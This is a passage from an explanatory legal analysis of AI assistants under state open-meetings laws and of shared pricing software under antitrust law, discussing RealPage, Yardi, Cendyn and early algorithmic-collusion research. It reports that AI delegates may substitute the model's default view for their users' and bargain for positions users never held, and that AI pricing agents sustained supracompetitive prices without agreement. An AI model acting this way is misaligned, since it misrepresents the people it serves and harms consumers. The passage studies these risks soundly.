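The opinions that agents wrote on their own also resembled one another. Their average similarity was 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the specific topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's default view was replacing the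 user's. A council member's delegate might therefore bargain for a position that the member never held. Low and Duys accept that even an agent that correctly predicts its user's wishes may have no authority to act on them.

### What officials have been told

Florida's cities have received the most direct warnings. The state's open meetings law, the Sunshine Law, applies whenever two or more members of a public body discuss something that may foreseeably come before it, so it can apply well below a quorum. In November 2025, the Florida League of Cities' *Legal 101* warned that officials may trigger the law if they collaborate in a shared AI workspace that "aggregates or circulates their feedback". It added that using an assistant to pass ideas between members raises the same concerns that the state's attorney general has long had about staff who act as intermediaries.

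The Florida League of Cities' *Top Legal Issues Checklist*, published in August 2026, asks whether staff can recognise a "tech-enabled quorum", such as two members commenting on the same AI-generated draft in a shared workspace. The League advises using AI individually, and opening a shared workspace only during an announced meeting with public access and minutes. The League is an association of cities and its advice is not binding, but it makes the modest claim that an exchange that would be illegal if relayed by a staff member is also illegal if relayed by software.

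Massachusetts offers much less guidance. Woodland and colleagues found that the state's Division of Open Government, which rules on complaints, had issued only one determination that touched on AI, and only tangentially. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) reported that the division issued 215 determination letters in 2025 alone. Woodland and colleagues urged the division to publish guidance on AI, but the questions they suggested concerned AI-written minutes and public comments, not assistants that carry views among members.

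Officials elsewhere have also focused on records. MRSC's *Hot Topics and Recent Developments*, a guide for local governments in Washington State, discusses whether they may use an AI notetaker for minutes. The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* (2025) concerned a request for a local government's ChatGPT outputs. The decision relied partly on a local policy that required people to review every output, and it did not decide whether an output could ever record an agency's final action.

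Kentucky may also be the state where using an AI go-between carries the least legal risk. According to the local news site lexingtonky.news, the attorney general now reads the state's law as excluding written communications such as emails, even when a series of them involves a quorum of members. If judges agree, members who typed their positions to an assistant would not be holding a meeting, even if the assistant freely passed those positions on to the others.

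The lack of rulings is poor evidence that the practice is rare. Someone has to suspect a private exchange before they can complain about it, and residents do not normally see what council members type to an assistant.

### Can software be a legal agent?

Iowa's test is the hardest to apply to software because Wiggins required a legal agent, and both the member and the agent must assent. Furler could show assent by doing what the supervisors asked. An assistant also does what its user asks, so a judge who looked only at conduct might find that it had assented too.

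But assent normally means accepting obligations to another person, including loyalty, and software cannot accept an obligation or answer for breaking one. A federal ruling supports this objection. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff denied legal privilege to 31 documents that a criminal defendant had produced with Anthropic's assistant Claude. According to McKamie (2026), in *LLMs in Municipal Practice*, the judge reasoned that an AI tool is not a lawyer and owes no duty of loyalty or confidentiality. The case was about privilege, so it does not decide who can be an agent in Iowa, but a council's lawyer could use the same reasoning to argue that nobody represented the absent members.

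The challengers would have two replies. One is that software is a tool, so anything it passes on is the member's own message. They would then not need to show that an agent was involved, because Iowa's definition of a meeting already includes gatherings "by electronic means". This reply works best for an assistant that forwards messages unchanged, but Justice Mansfield's objection is also strongest there, because he thought that people who exchange messages by mail are not gathering at all. An assistant that weighs objections and suggests compromises acts much more like Furler and is harder to describe as mail.

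The other reply is to look for a go-between among the people behind the software. A clerk who sets up an assistant to collect members' positions and draft a motion that will pass is doing much of Furler's job, and can agree to do it. The vendor is less likely to qualify. It usually has a contract with the city but knows nothing about the motion, so it has hardly agreed to speak for one member to another.

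An Iowa judge would have good reason to accept one of these replies, because the legislature told courts to resolve ambiguities in favour of openness. But Wiggins drew his agency theory from the common law, which makes it hard to treat software as an agent.

A statute that expressly covers intermediaries largely avoids the problem. California's Brown Act prohibits a majority from deliberating through intermediaries, and it does not require the intermediary to agree to anything or owe anyone loyalty. A judge can ask whether members learned one another's views through the assistant. Oregon's wording leaves more room for argument because it defines an intermediary as a person. Even so, members who knowingly exchange positions through software may be communicating directly with each other.

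### Four arrangements under four tests

The five-member council with the library budget, where three members make a quorum, shows how much the assistant's design matters. The table gives the likely result in each state, by analogy with the cases about human go-betweens.

| Arrangement | California | Iowa | Texas | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate private chats | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Lawful unless members agree to follow the advice |
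| Shared draft with comments | Probable violation | Probable violation if members comment at about the same time | Offence for a member who knows that a quorum is deliberating | Probable violation if members settle on a text |
| Assistant that remembers all members | Probable violation if it passes on positions | Uncertain, because it may need a legal agent | No offence until a member realises what is happening | Probably lawful without an agreement |
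| Delegates that bargain | Probable violation | Uncertain, though members have clearly given authority | Offence if members know and the delegates' messages count as theirs | Probable violation if members accept the deal |

If A, B and C each ask the assistant about library costs in separate private chats, and nothing passes between those chats, they have exchanged no views. In Texas, separate calls to a city manager might count as deliberation because the definition in the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 551. Open Meetings* mentions "another person". Software is not a person in the ordinary sense, so members who put the same questions to an assistant may run less risk.

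In Wisconsin, the danger comes from what members agree to beforehand. If the three decide to vote for whatever cut the assistant recommends, they have agreed to act together before hearing the recommendation.

**A shared draft with comments.** Members' comments on the same draft are written messages to one another, so the AI makes little difference. The Massachusetts rules on social media are a useful guide. Woodland (2026) explains in *Massachusetts Municipal Leader Guide* that a member who sends an opinion to a quorum is deliberating even if nobody replies. For posts that colleagues might see by chance, the attorney general's office examines whom the writer meant to address, and it is more likely to infer that the writer meant colleagues when the group is small and closed. A council's private workspace is very small and closed. By the same reasoning, a thumbs-up on a colleague's comment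 could count as a reply, and deleting the thread afterwards would not undo the violation.

The outcome in Iowa is less certain when members comment over several days, because its courts treat separate gatherings as one meeting only if they happen close together in time. In Wisconsin, conflicting comments from three members might not amount to an agreement, but a final text that all three approve probably would.

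Suppose an assistant remembers its chats with all the members of a public body. Member A tells it privately that 5 per cent would be tolerable. When B later asks what might pass, the assistant replies that a colleague could accept 5 per cent. The Brown Act forbids an employee to do this when briefing members one at a time. If the assistant then tells C what A and B would accept, the positions of a quorum have passed through it.

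The case is weaker if the assistant never mentions a colleague and A's remark only influences a draft for B. California's lawyers would then have to show that the draft conveyed A's position. They might succeed if B knew that the assistant drew on everyone's chats, because B could then read the draft as a sign of what colleagues would accept. If B did not know this, the draft might look like any other advice.

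**Delegates that bargain** act on instructions from the members who chose them, so no member can say that their views leaked by accident. Suppose the three delegates trade offers overnight and return with 5 per cent, and each member accepts. In 1976 Wisconsin's Supreme Court warned about members who agree through mutual representatives to vote the same way, which closely describes this arrangement. A Wisconsin court could infer the agreement from the three acceptances.

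In Iowa, an AI delegate would satisfy the part of the test that is usually hardest to prove, because a member's written instructions show exactly what authority it had. A delegate that chooses which concessions to make also has discretion, which makes it a proxy rather than a conduit under Mansfield's distinction. The remaining question is whether software can be an agent. It would be strange if members could avoid Iowa's law by replacing a county administrator with software that bargains for them more actively than she did.

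The Texas offence requires a member to take part in at least one communication in the series, but a member may send nothing after instructing the delegate. Prosecutors would then have to argue that the delegate's messages were the member's own, which is easier if the member approved each offer than if the delegate acted alone.

### What a member has to know

Members usually know when a human go-between is passing on their views. The Warren County supervisors knew what Furler was doing because she came back with their colleagues' objections. An assistant with shared memory can relay a member's view before anyone realises it can do so.

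In Texas this ignorance is a defence, because the offence depends on what a member knew when they communicated. A's first chat about the library is therefore not an offence if A believed it was private. This changes once the assistant tells A that two colleagues could accept 5 per cent. If A then asks it to find out whether they would go to 7, A knows that three members are involved and is using the assistant to negotiate with them.

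Delegates that choose their own deliberations could postpone this moment indefinitely. A member whose agent worked like Habermolt's might learn of a negotiation only from a weekly email, or not at all if they didn't read it.

Ignorance gives much less protection in a civil case. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, the state found violations in 144 determinations in 2025, and intentional violations in only six of them. A hypothetical case in Woodland's guide closely resembles an accidental relay. Bob, who sits on a three-member subcommittee, posts his opinion online for the general public, forgetting that his colleague Sally can see it. She replies in support, and they have probably broken the law even though he never meant to address her. If an assistant showed Sally an opinion that Bob had typed in confidence, and she answered through the assistant, an official might reason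 the same way, but Bob would have a better excuse because he did not publish anything.

Woodland and colleagues suggest that Massachusetts consider requiring proof of intent before finding a violation. They want to protect officials who use social media in good faith. But the same change would excuse members whose assistant relays their views without their knowledge, even though residents would still lose the public discussion.

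Despite the broad wording of California's Brown Act, it is unclear whether the Act covers members who did not know that their chats were connected. The Act has no separate requirement of intent, but it prohibits a majority from using a series of communications to deliberate, and these members could plausibly say that they had not used the assistant for that purpose. That argument would be hard to make once the assistant had quoted a colleague to them.

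### Why the same process can be lawful in public

Open meetings laws do not prohibit AI mediation as such. A council could run the Habermas Machine's procedure during an announced meeting. Members would submit their opinions on the library budget, the system would display draft motions, and members would criticise them before voting. Residents could follow the exchange and comment where the rules allow. In California, if the same three members typed the same words into a private workspace the night before, they would probably have held an illegal meeting.

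Texas even allows part of this process outside a meeting. Under state law, a written exchange among members is not a deliberation if it appears in real time on the body's own online message board, which the public must be able to view and search. Each message must stay up for at least 30 days. Only members and authorised staff may post, staff must give their name and title, and nobody may vote there. A council could probably have an employee post the AI system's draft statements under the employee's own name, let members criticise them on the board, and hold the vote at a meeting.

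In California, two members of a large council can break the law even when their exchange is public. The Brown Act prohibits a member from responding directly to a colleague's social media post about the body's business, according to CALBHBC's *Brown Act*, a copy of the law from an association of Californian behavioral health boards. A council there that wanted AI mediation would be safer using it in the meeting itself.

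Moving the process into the open may make members less candid. A member may be willing to tell a private assistant that 5 per cent would be tolerable, but not to write it where the library's supporters can read it. Private mediation might well produce agreements that a public session would not. Nebraska's judges had a similar benefit in mind when they defended members' freedom to suggest alternatives to one another privately. The Habermas Machine experiments cannot show how much agreement would remain if the process were public, because their participants had no voters to answer to.

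The more of a council's disagreements a mediator settles in private, the weaker the case for using it, because residents hear members argue out only what remains. If it settles everything in 15 minutes, only the vote is left for the public meeting. Publishing the winning statement afterwards would not fix this, since residents would still not know which alternatives the system had discarded or how it had expected each member to vote.

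## When does using the same pricing software count as collusion?

Competitors in the United States may buy the same pricing software and end up charging the same prices, as long as they have not agreed with one another to do so. In most software cases, the parties dispute what counts as evidence of an agreement when the firms deal only with the vendor. Two federal appeals courts considered this question for hotels that used the same vendor and reached opposite results, largely because the guests who sued in each case described the flow of data differently.

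### Why charging the same price is not enough

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as covering only unreasonable restraints. Anyone who sues must show that separate firms made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. The agreement can be unspoken. Judges look for a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and accept circumstantial evidence because outsiders rarely have direct evidence.

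Parallel conduct alone does not meet this standard. In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), a cinema in suburban Baltimore asked several film distributors for new releases, and all refused, preferring cinemas downtown. The jury accepted that each distributor had its own commercial reasons. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict and said it had never treated parallel behaviour as conclusive proof of an agreement. The rule is also practical, because a judge who prohibited two petrol stations from reacting to each other's prices would be requiring the owners to ignore prices they can easily see.

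In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court applied the same idea to the start of a lawsuit. Telephone and internet customers had accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Court dismissed the case because each company might have stayed out anyway, and the customers had not alleged facts that made an agreement plausible. A case dismissed at this stage never reaches discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents. This makes software cases unusually hard to start, because the best evidence of how a program uses rivals' data is in the vendor's code.

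To get past this stage, customers usually point to both parallel conduct and what lawyers call plus factors. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) lists three kinds: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. The first two often prove little in a market with few sellers, because every seller has a motive to keep prices high and a reason not to start a price war.

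### A letter in Texas and a message in Lithuania

*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) is the classic American example of an agreement organised through a hub. In 1934 the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients. He asked them to require cheaper cinemas, which showed their major films later, to charge at least 25 cents and not to show the films in double bills. The distributors largely imposed these restrictions.

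The Supreme Court inferred an agreement without proof that the distributors had discussed the letter with one another. It reasoned that each distributor knew the others had received the same request and that the plan needed their cooperation. A distributor that imposed the terms alone risked losing business, but all of them could profit if they acted together. The distributors also failed to call the executives who could have testified that each company decided independently. The Court added that it did not need to find a separate agreement among the distributors, since it was enough that they joined the scheme "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited".

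American enforcement agencies have applied this reasoning to pricing software. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), they argue that a vendor can propose collective action and that competitors can accept by signing a contract with the vendor. In their view, this can be collusion even if the competitors never deal with each other directly and don't always charge the recommended price.

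The European Union's Court of Justice considered a closer technological equivalent in *Eturas* (2016). Lithuanian travel agents sold trips through a shared online booking system called E-TURAS. In 2009 its administrator used the system's internal mail to announce a 3 per cent cap on discounts for online bookings, then changed the software to apply it. Agents could still give larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined the company that ran the system and 30 travel agencies.

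The Court held that an agent who knew what the message said could be presumed to have joined a "concerted practice", the EU term for coordination short of a full agreement. An agent could rebut the presumption by objecting, reporting the message to the authorities or showing that it had regularly given larger discounts. But proof that the administrator had sent the message did not establish that an agent had read it. The Lithuanian courts could infer this from other evidence, as long as agents had a fair chance to show that they had not seen the message.

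In both cases, the hub told every participant what it was asking the others to do. Pricing software normally shows each client only its own recommendation, so a hotel manager who sees a recommended price of $150 learns nothing about the hotel across the street. To find a common understanding, a judge has to look at what else the manager knew, including what the vendor said when it sold the software.

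### RealPage: an agreement with the vendor

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The landlords supply nonpublic data from their own leases, such as the rents tenants actually pay, and RealPage uses the combined data to recommend a price for each flat. Landlords can reject the recommendation. The US Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added several large landlords as defendants. The plaintiffs alleged that RealPage made it much easier to accept its recommendations than to refuse them.

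In a July 2026 filing about one of these landlords, Willow Bridge, the Justice Department said that RealPage had used landlords' confidential data both to train its software and to run it. The department alleged that the landlords had agreed with RealPage to align their prices and understood that the software was likely to have this effect. The alleged agreements are between each landlord and RealPage, so the department could try to win without proving that the landlords agreed with one another. It would then have to show that the arrangements harmed competition.

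Renters brought their own lawsuits in late 2022 and early 2023. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that they sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. In December 2023, Judge Waverly Crenshaw, who heard the combined cases in Tennessee, found a horizontal agreement among the landlords plausible. He relied mainly on the exchange of data, because each landlord had given RealPage its confidential figures knowing that the company would require the same from competitors and use everyone's figures to recommend rents.

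Most of the defendants have since paid to settle. On 15 October 2026, the court gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359,925,000, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action* by Robins Kaplan, the law firm representing the renters. The firm describes the litigation as ongoing. RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025, in a deal that restricts its use of competitors' data. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains no admission, and the parties agreed to it without a trial.

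Several public authorities are still pursuing RealPage. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that in July 2026 a federal judge ruled that the attorneys general of the District of Columbia and four states could seek fines and injunctions, but that the renters' settlements barred them from claiming damages for residents. The settlements are weak evidence that the landlords broke the law, since a defendant facing triple damages may settle a case it would probably win.

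### Yardi: what the source code can prove

In *Duffy v. Yardi*, renters in Washington State sued Yardi Systems, which sells the pricing software RENTmaximizer, and several of its landlord clients. They alleged that Yardi invited landlords to trade sensitive information for the ability to raise rents without fear that competitors would undercut them. In December 2024 Judge Robert Lasnik let the case proceed. According to Morgan Lewis' *US District Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims* (2024), he found it plausible that the landlords had accepted the invitation by signing up. They allegedly understood that sharing their data was worthwhile only if competitors did the same. This closely follows *Interstate Circuit*, where the distributors' compliance, rather than a software contract, showed acceptance.

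In October 2025, California's Alameda County Superior Court rejected similar claims in *Mach v. Yardi Systems, Inc* (2025), after Yardi had produced evidence of how its software worked. The court granted the defendants summary judgment, which ended the case without a trial. Yardi's lawyers say its source code confirms that the software does not rely on confidential competitor data. Inside Class Actions calls the decision the first summary judgment ruling on algorithmic price fixing, and reports that the court described Yardi's evidence as "critical".

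Yardi then asked Lasnik for the same result, but he largely refused in October 2026 and let the renters seek more evidence from landlords, according to Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*. He had already dismissed the landlords from outside Washington State because his court had no jurisdiction over them.

The source code can show whether Yardi combined its clients' data, but not what the landlords believed or promised when they signed up. If they all thought the software would stop them from undercutting one another, and agreed to follow it for that reason, they could have fixed prices even if the program never used a rival's data. But that would be much harder to prove, because the renters would lose their best evidence that the landlords had depended on one another.

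### One vendor, two appeals courts

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used pricing software from the Cendyn Group. Each hotel continuously sent its prices and occupancy to a program called GuestRev, which recommended room rates at least once a day. Another Cendyn product collected competitors' public prices. Hotel employees could reject the recommendations if they had special permission. Cendyn advertised that clients accepted 90 per cent of its recommendations.

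The guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. They also dropped their appeal on the claim that the hotels had agreed with one another to use the software and follow its recommendations. Their remaining claim was that the separate licences, taken together, had raised prices. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Bea (2025) rejected that claim for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States. He reasoned that the licences required hotels to pay for software but did not restrict how they competed for guests.

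Bea compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. All the hotels may start charging for late check-out, but each still has a reason to offer a better deal than the others. He thought the guests' argument would lead to absurd results, such as a hotel having to defend its room rates in court because it had hired someone to paint the dining room.

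The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objected that Bea had created a new category of agreements that escape scrutiny, even though experts agree that shared pricing software can raise prices and help firms collude. The objection has some force because a research firm tells hotels about their guests, while a pricing vendor recommends the price itself and may know what it is recommending to competitors. But the decision is narrower than the criticism suggests. Bea wrote that his analysis might change if the vendor had shared the hotels' confidential information. He also said that making recommendations optional would not protect hotels that agreed to follow them. He did not decide whether a hotel may give a third party the power to set its prices. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

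In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, guests sued casino-hotels in Atlantic City, New Jersey, over the same products. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that the guests had not alleged that the hotels' data were "pooled or otherwise commingled" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, read the same complaint differently and revived the case. Judge McKee pointed to the allegation that Cendyn's software processed each hotel's nonpublic data "along with" its competitors' nonpublic data. The guests also alleged that every hotel knew this and knew that the others did too.

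The Third Circuit found enough other evidence in the complaint to make an agreement plausible:

- **Prices and occupancy.** In 2022 the hotels together rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25 per cent more for them.
- **The casinos.** An empty room also costs a casino-hotel a possible gambler, so the guests argued that at least some hotels should have cut their rates when occupancy fell.
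- **Pressure to comply.** Cendyn allegedly told hotels to override its recommendations only in cases of "need and extreme circumstances", and scored them on how often they did so.
- **The vendor's message.** A Cendyn executive had encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom" when competition became fierce.

The hotels replied that they had adopted the software at different times over 14 years, which makes a conspiracy look unlikely. McKee answered that the guests were complaining about how the hotels used it together from 2018, not about when each had bought it. The software could also have become more useful for collusion as it improved and more competitors joined. This answer is reasonable at an early stage of the case. But the first hotel to sign up, in 2004, could not have been relying on competitors that had not yet joined, so the guests will need evidence that its understanding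 later changed.

McKee was less convincing when he said he could think of "no other explanation" for the hotels' failure to cut their rates. Hotels in a concentrated market may fear that competitors will match any cut, as he had acknowledged a few pages earlier. The hotels may also have learned from the software that some guests would pay more than expected. The court accepted the guests' allegations as true only to decide whether the case could proceed, and stressed that it drew no conclusions about how the software worked.

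The Third Circuit's decision can be reconciled with *Gibson*, because the courts considered different claims and different allegations about the data. But Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict and say the decision could lead to Supreme Court review. Oddly, both cases may have involved the same product, and neither court has yet seen evidence that would settle whether Cendyn pooled its clients' data.

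| Case | Data from clients | Alleged pooling | Output and freedom to reject it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage (renters' case) | Nonpublic lease data, including actual rents | Yes | Recommended rents, which landlords could reject | 41 defendants have settled; the renters' lawyers say the litigation continues |
| *Duffy v. Yardi* | Commercially sensitive rental data | Yes, but Yardi denies it | Recommended rents, which landlords could reject | Yardi largely lost its bid to end the case early |
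| *Mach v. Yardi* | Nonpublic rental data | Yes, but Yardi's evidence contradicted it | Recommended rents, which landlords could reject | Defendants won in the trial court in 2025 |
| *Gibson v. Cendyn* | Nonpublic prices and occupancy | No | Recommended room rates; overriding them required permission | Defendants won; Supreme Court declined to hear the case |
| *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars* | Nonpublic prices and occupancy | Yes | Recommended room rates; the vendor allegedly discouraged overrides | Third Circuit revived the case in July 2026; further review is possible |

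### Illegal in itself, or only if harm outweighs benefit?

A court that finds an agreement in a Section 1 case must still decide whether the agreement is illegal. Judges treat some agreements, such as a plain deal among competitors to fix prices, as illegal in themselves, or "per se." They assess most others under the rule of reason, which requires them to study the market and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

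Whether a court applies the per se rule or the rule of reason can decide a case. Suppose guests prove that the Station, the Harbour and the Park agreed to follow their vendor's recommendations. Under the per se rule, the hotels have broken the law even if $150 was a sensible price for a festival weekend. Under the rule of reason, the guests must also show that the arrangement harmed competition in a properly defined market. The hotels can then reply that better forecasts helped them fill rooms that would have stayed empty.

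The judges in the two main rental cases applied different rules. Crenshaw chose the rule of reason for RealPage, as Law360's *Algorithm Price Fixing Ruling May Lower Antitrust Claims Bar* explains. Lasnik treated the claims against Yardi as per se price fixing, which Holland & Knight (2024) described as a departure from all earlier decisions on algorithmic collusion. The renters suing Yardi must still prove a conspiracy. If they do, they will not have to show actual harm to competition, according to two Holland & Knight lawyers quoted by Multifamily Dive.

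The argument for the per se rule is that software should not change how the law treats a familiar offence. If landlords agree to let a third party set their rents, they have stopped competing on price, whatever method it uses. The Third Circuit quoted a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC. Under her test, if "a guy named Bob" may not collect confidential pricing plans from everyone in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

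Those who favor the rule of reason argue that judges reserve the per se rule for conduct that almost always harms competition, and that judges have little experience with this kind of software. Landlords who receive optional recommendations have not clearly fixed a price. American courts also use the rule of reason to assess exchanges of information among competitors.

Whether using the same pricing software counts as collusion should probably depend on what the evidence shows the firms agreed to do. An agreement to charge whatever the software recommends is price fixing, even if the software is new. If the firms agreed only to share data and each sets its own price, the effects of that agreement need a closer look. But the same contracts, and the same rate of accepting recommended prices, can be consistent with either agreement.

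### The case for the software

Vendors say their products help firms compete. A landlord that can predict demand will not leave flats empty at a rent nobody will pay. RealPage's lawyer Stephen Weissman told Fortune (2025) that the nonpublic data included rents typically lower than advertised ones, so using the data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Some theoretical work supports the general point. In a 2019 article cited by the Third Circuit, Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker found that better forecasts can make collusion harder, because each firm is more tempted to undercut the others when it expects customers to be willing to pay high prices.

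This defence explains why a firm would want forecasting software, but not why the software would need confidential data from the firm's competitors. A vendor could forecast demand from a client's own bookings, public prices and events such as the festival. It would have to show that the confidential data improved the forecasts enough to justify the risk. The effect on rents is also hard to measure, because software that responds to rising demand will recommend higher rents even in a competitive market.

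The defendants also stress that clients are free to reject the advice. This is not a complete defence, since competitors who agree on a price have fixed it even if some later cheat. In 1960 the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association that had circulated a price list, although the dealers used it only as a starting point for bargaining. But the dealers had agreed on the list, and if hotels have made no agreement, their freedom to reject the advice suggests that each is still making its own decisions.

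Both sides therefore rely on how often clients accept the recommendations. The Third Circuit thought a 90 per cent acceptance rate supported an inference of agreement, while Bea noted that a hotel might simply trust the advice or find it convenient. The figure comes from Cendyn's marketing, and on its own it is consistent with any of these explanations. It would be more useful to know whether hotels accept recommendations more often in towns where their competitors also use Cendyn, and whether they accept increases more readily than cuts.

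Finally, the defendants say that the hotels had no agreement with one another. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, asked the Third Circuit whether petrol stations would break the law by using Excel spreadsheets with the same pricing formulas. McKee replied that people use such spreadsheets separately, while Cendyn's software allegedly gathered the hotels' private data and gave it back to them as recommendations. His answer protects much ordinary business software, but it also makes pooling private data the main thing that separates a shared tool from a possible conspiracy.

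### California and New York change the rules

Two states passed laws on pricing software in October 2025. California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitor data to recommend or influence a price or another commercial term. The definition does not require the data to be private or pooled.

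The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else to adopt its recommended price. California's antitrust law already prohibited agreements to restrain trade in general terms. The ban on coercion goes further because it doesn't require proof that competitors agreed. The law doesn't define coercion, so judges will have to decide whether it includes measures such as scoring clients on how often they override a recommendation.

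AB 325 also makes it easier to sue. Plaintiffs under California's antitrust law must still allege facts that make an agreement plausible, but they no longer need to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could help customers who can show parallel prices and a shared vendor but have not yet seen the source code.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents, but it is stricter. It targets software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting information such as rents, supply or lease renewal dates from two or more landlords, analysing it by computer, and recommending rents or other lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations can break the law without ever communicating with another landlord. Like California's law, New York's does not distinguish between public and private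 data.

RealPage challenged the New York law in federal court in November 2025, before it took effect. It argued that the First Amendment protects its recommendations as speech, and that the state had banned even advice based on public information. The second argument is stronger. Advice to charge a particular rent looks like speech, and a ban on it is harder to justify when it relies only on public information. New York's best reply is that it regulates how competitors coordinate their prices. States have long been able to prohibit price fixing, even though competitors usually do it by talking to each other.

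### A general-purpose model with no rival's data

If the Station, the Harbour and the Park each took advice from the same general-purpose AI assistant, and it kept their bookings separate, they would probably be safe under Section 1. The nearest precedent is *Gibson*, where the Las Vegas hotels also chose the same adviser independently and the guests did not allege that it shared confidential information. *Cornish-Adebiyi* would not much help guests suing the three hotels either, because the assistant resembles the separately used spreadsheets that McKee distinguished from Cendyn's software. In Ohlhausen's analogy, the assistant would be a Bob who advises many clients but does not collect their secrets.

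The managers could even use the assistant to predict each other's prices. If the Park's manager knows that the Harbour relies on it, she can enter her best guess of the Harbour's bookings and see what it recommends. She learns nothing confidential, and as long as she acts alone, American law treats her much like a petrol station owner who checks the prices across the road. Yet she would have less of the uncertainty that normally keeps prices down. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that two AI agents running on the same model could keep prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level without any agreement.

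A few changes to the facts would put the hotels at much greater risk. The most obvious would be if the managers agreed with each other to follow the advice, which Bea said would undoubtedly be illegal. If the vendor told every hotel in town that the product works best when nobody undercuts, and the hotels signed up knowing their competitors had received the same pitch, guests could rely on *Interstate Circuit*. In the EU, a hotel that received such a message through the system might have to object or report it, as the Lithuanian travel agents should have done.

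The vendor could also create a problem by training a later version of the assistant on the hotels' private conversations. The assistant might then use one hotel's plans when advising another, even though no manager could open a competitor's account. The Justice Department's claims against RealPage cover training as well as daily use. A court would still need evidence that the hotels had some understanding of what the vendor was doing before it could infer that they had agreed to it. The law is also less certain if the hotels let the assistant set their rates automatically, because *Gibson* left open whether a binding delegation of pricing can restrain trade.

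State law may matter more when the assistant can search the internet. An assistant that checks competitors' advertised prices before answering might count as a common pricing algorithm in California, but the hotels would still be safe there unless they had made an agreement or been coerced. Landlords in New York would face a greater risk, because an assistant that reads several landlords' public listings, analyses them and recommends a rent seems to perform all three steps of the coordinating function. A landlord could argue that reading a website is not collecting information "from" its owner. If judges reject that argument, New York landlords could break the law by asking an ordinary chatbot what to charge, even though hotels in the same city could safely follow the same advice.

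## Do algorithms raise prices without any agreement?

Pricing programs can keep prices above the competitive level even when the firms using them have no agreement. Researchers have shown this repeatedly in simulated markets, and data from German petrol stations suggest the same. American law mostly permits such pricing, so it matters how easily it arises and whether it arises more easily when rivals use similar software.

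### How the threat of retaliation works

Suppose the two petrol stations on opposite sides of the road each earn $1,000 a day when both charge a high price and $600 when both charge the competitive price. If only one charges the competitive price, it attracts most of the drivers and earns $1,500, while its rival earns $200. If the stations were open for only one day, each owner would earn more by charging the competitive price, whatever the other did.

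Undercutting can become unprofitable when the owners compete every day. Suppose each owner would respond to a price cut by charging the competitive price from then on. Undercutting then earns the owner an extra $500 on the first day but loses the owner $400 on every later day. A patient owner would therefore not undercut, though one who cares only about today still would.

Economists measure patience with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. Keeping the high price is worth 1,000/(1 − δ) in total, and undercutting is worth 1,500 + 600δ/(1 − δ). The high price therefore lasts only if both owners have

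δ ≥ (1,500 − 1,000) / (1,500 − 600) ≈ 0.56.

The threat works only if the owners notice price cuts. If each misses half of the other's cuts, the minimum δ rises to about 0.71, according to a formula that Keppo and colleagues derive for rivals with incomplete data. Speed also matters because, as the economists Clark and Ershov point out, a firm that cuts its price has very little time to profit when its rival's software reacts quickly.

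To compare experiments, economists often use an index called the profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The profit gain is 0 if firms earn what they would under competition, and 1 if they earn what a single owner of all of them could. In the petrol example, if each station would earn $600 under competition and $1,000 under a monopoly but earns $900, the profit gain is 300/400, or 0.75. It measures profits, so it doesn't always reflect how badly customers do. If firms raise prices above the monopoly level, they lose enough sales that their profit gain falls, even though customers pay more.

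### Programs that learn by trial and error

The best-known simulations come from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of scores for each action in each situation. Two sellers each chose from 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. That made 225 situations and 3,375 scores for each program. After every round, the program updated the score for the price it had just charged:

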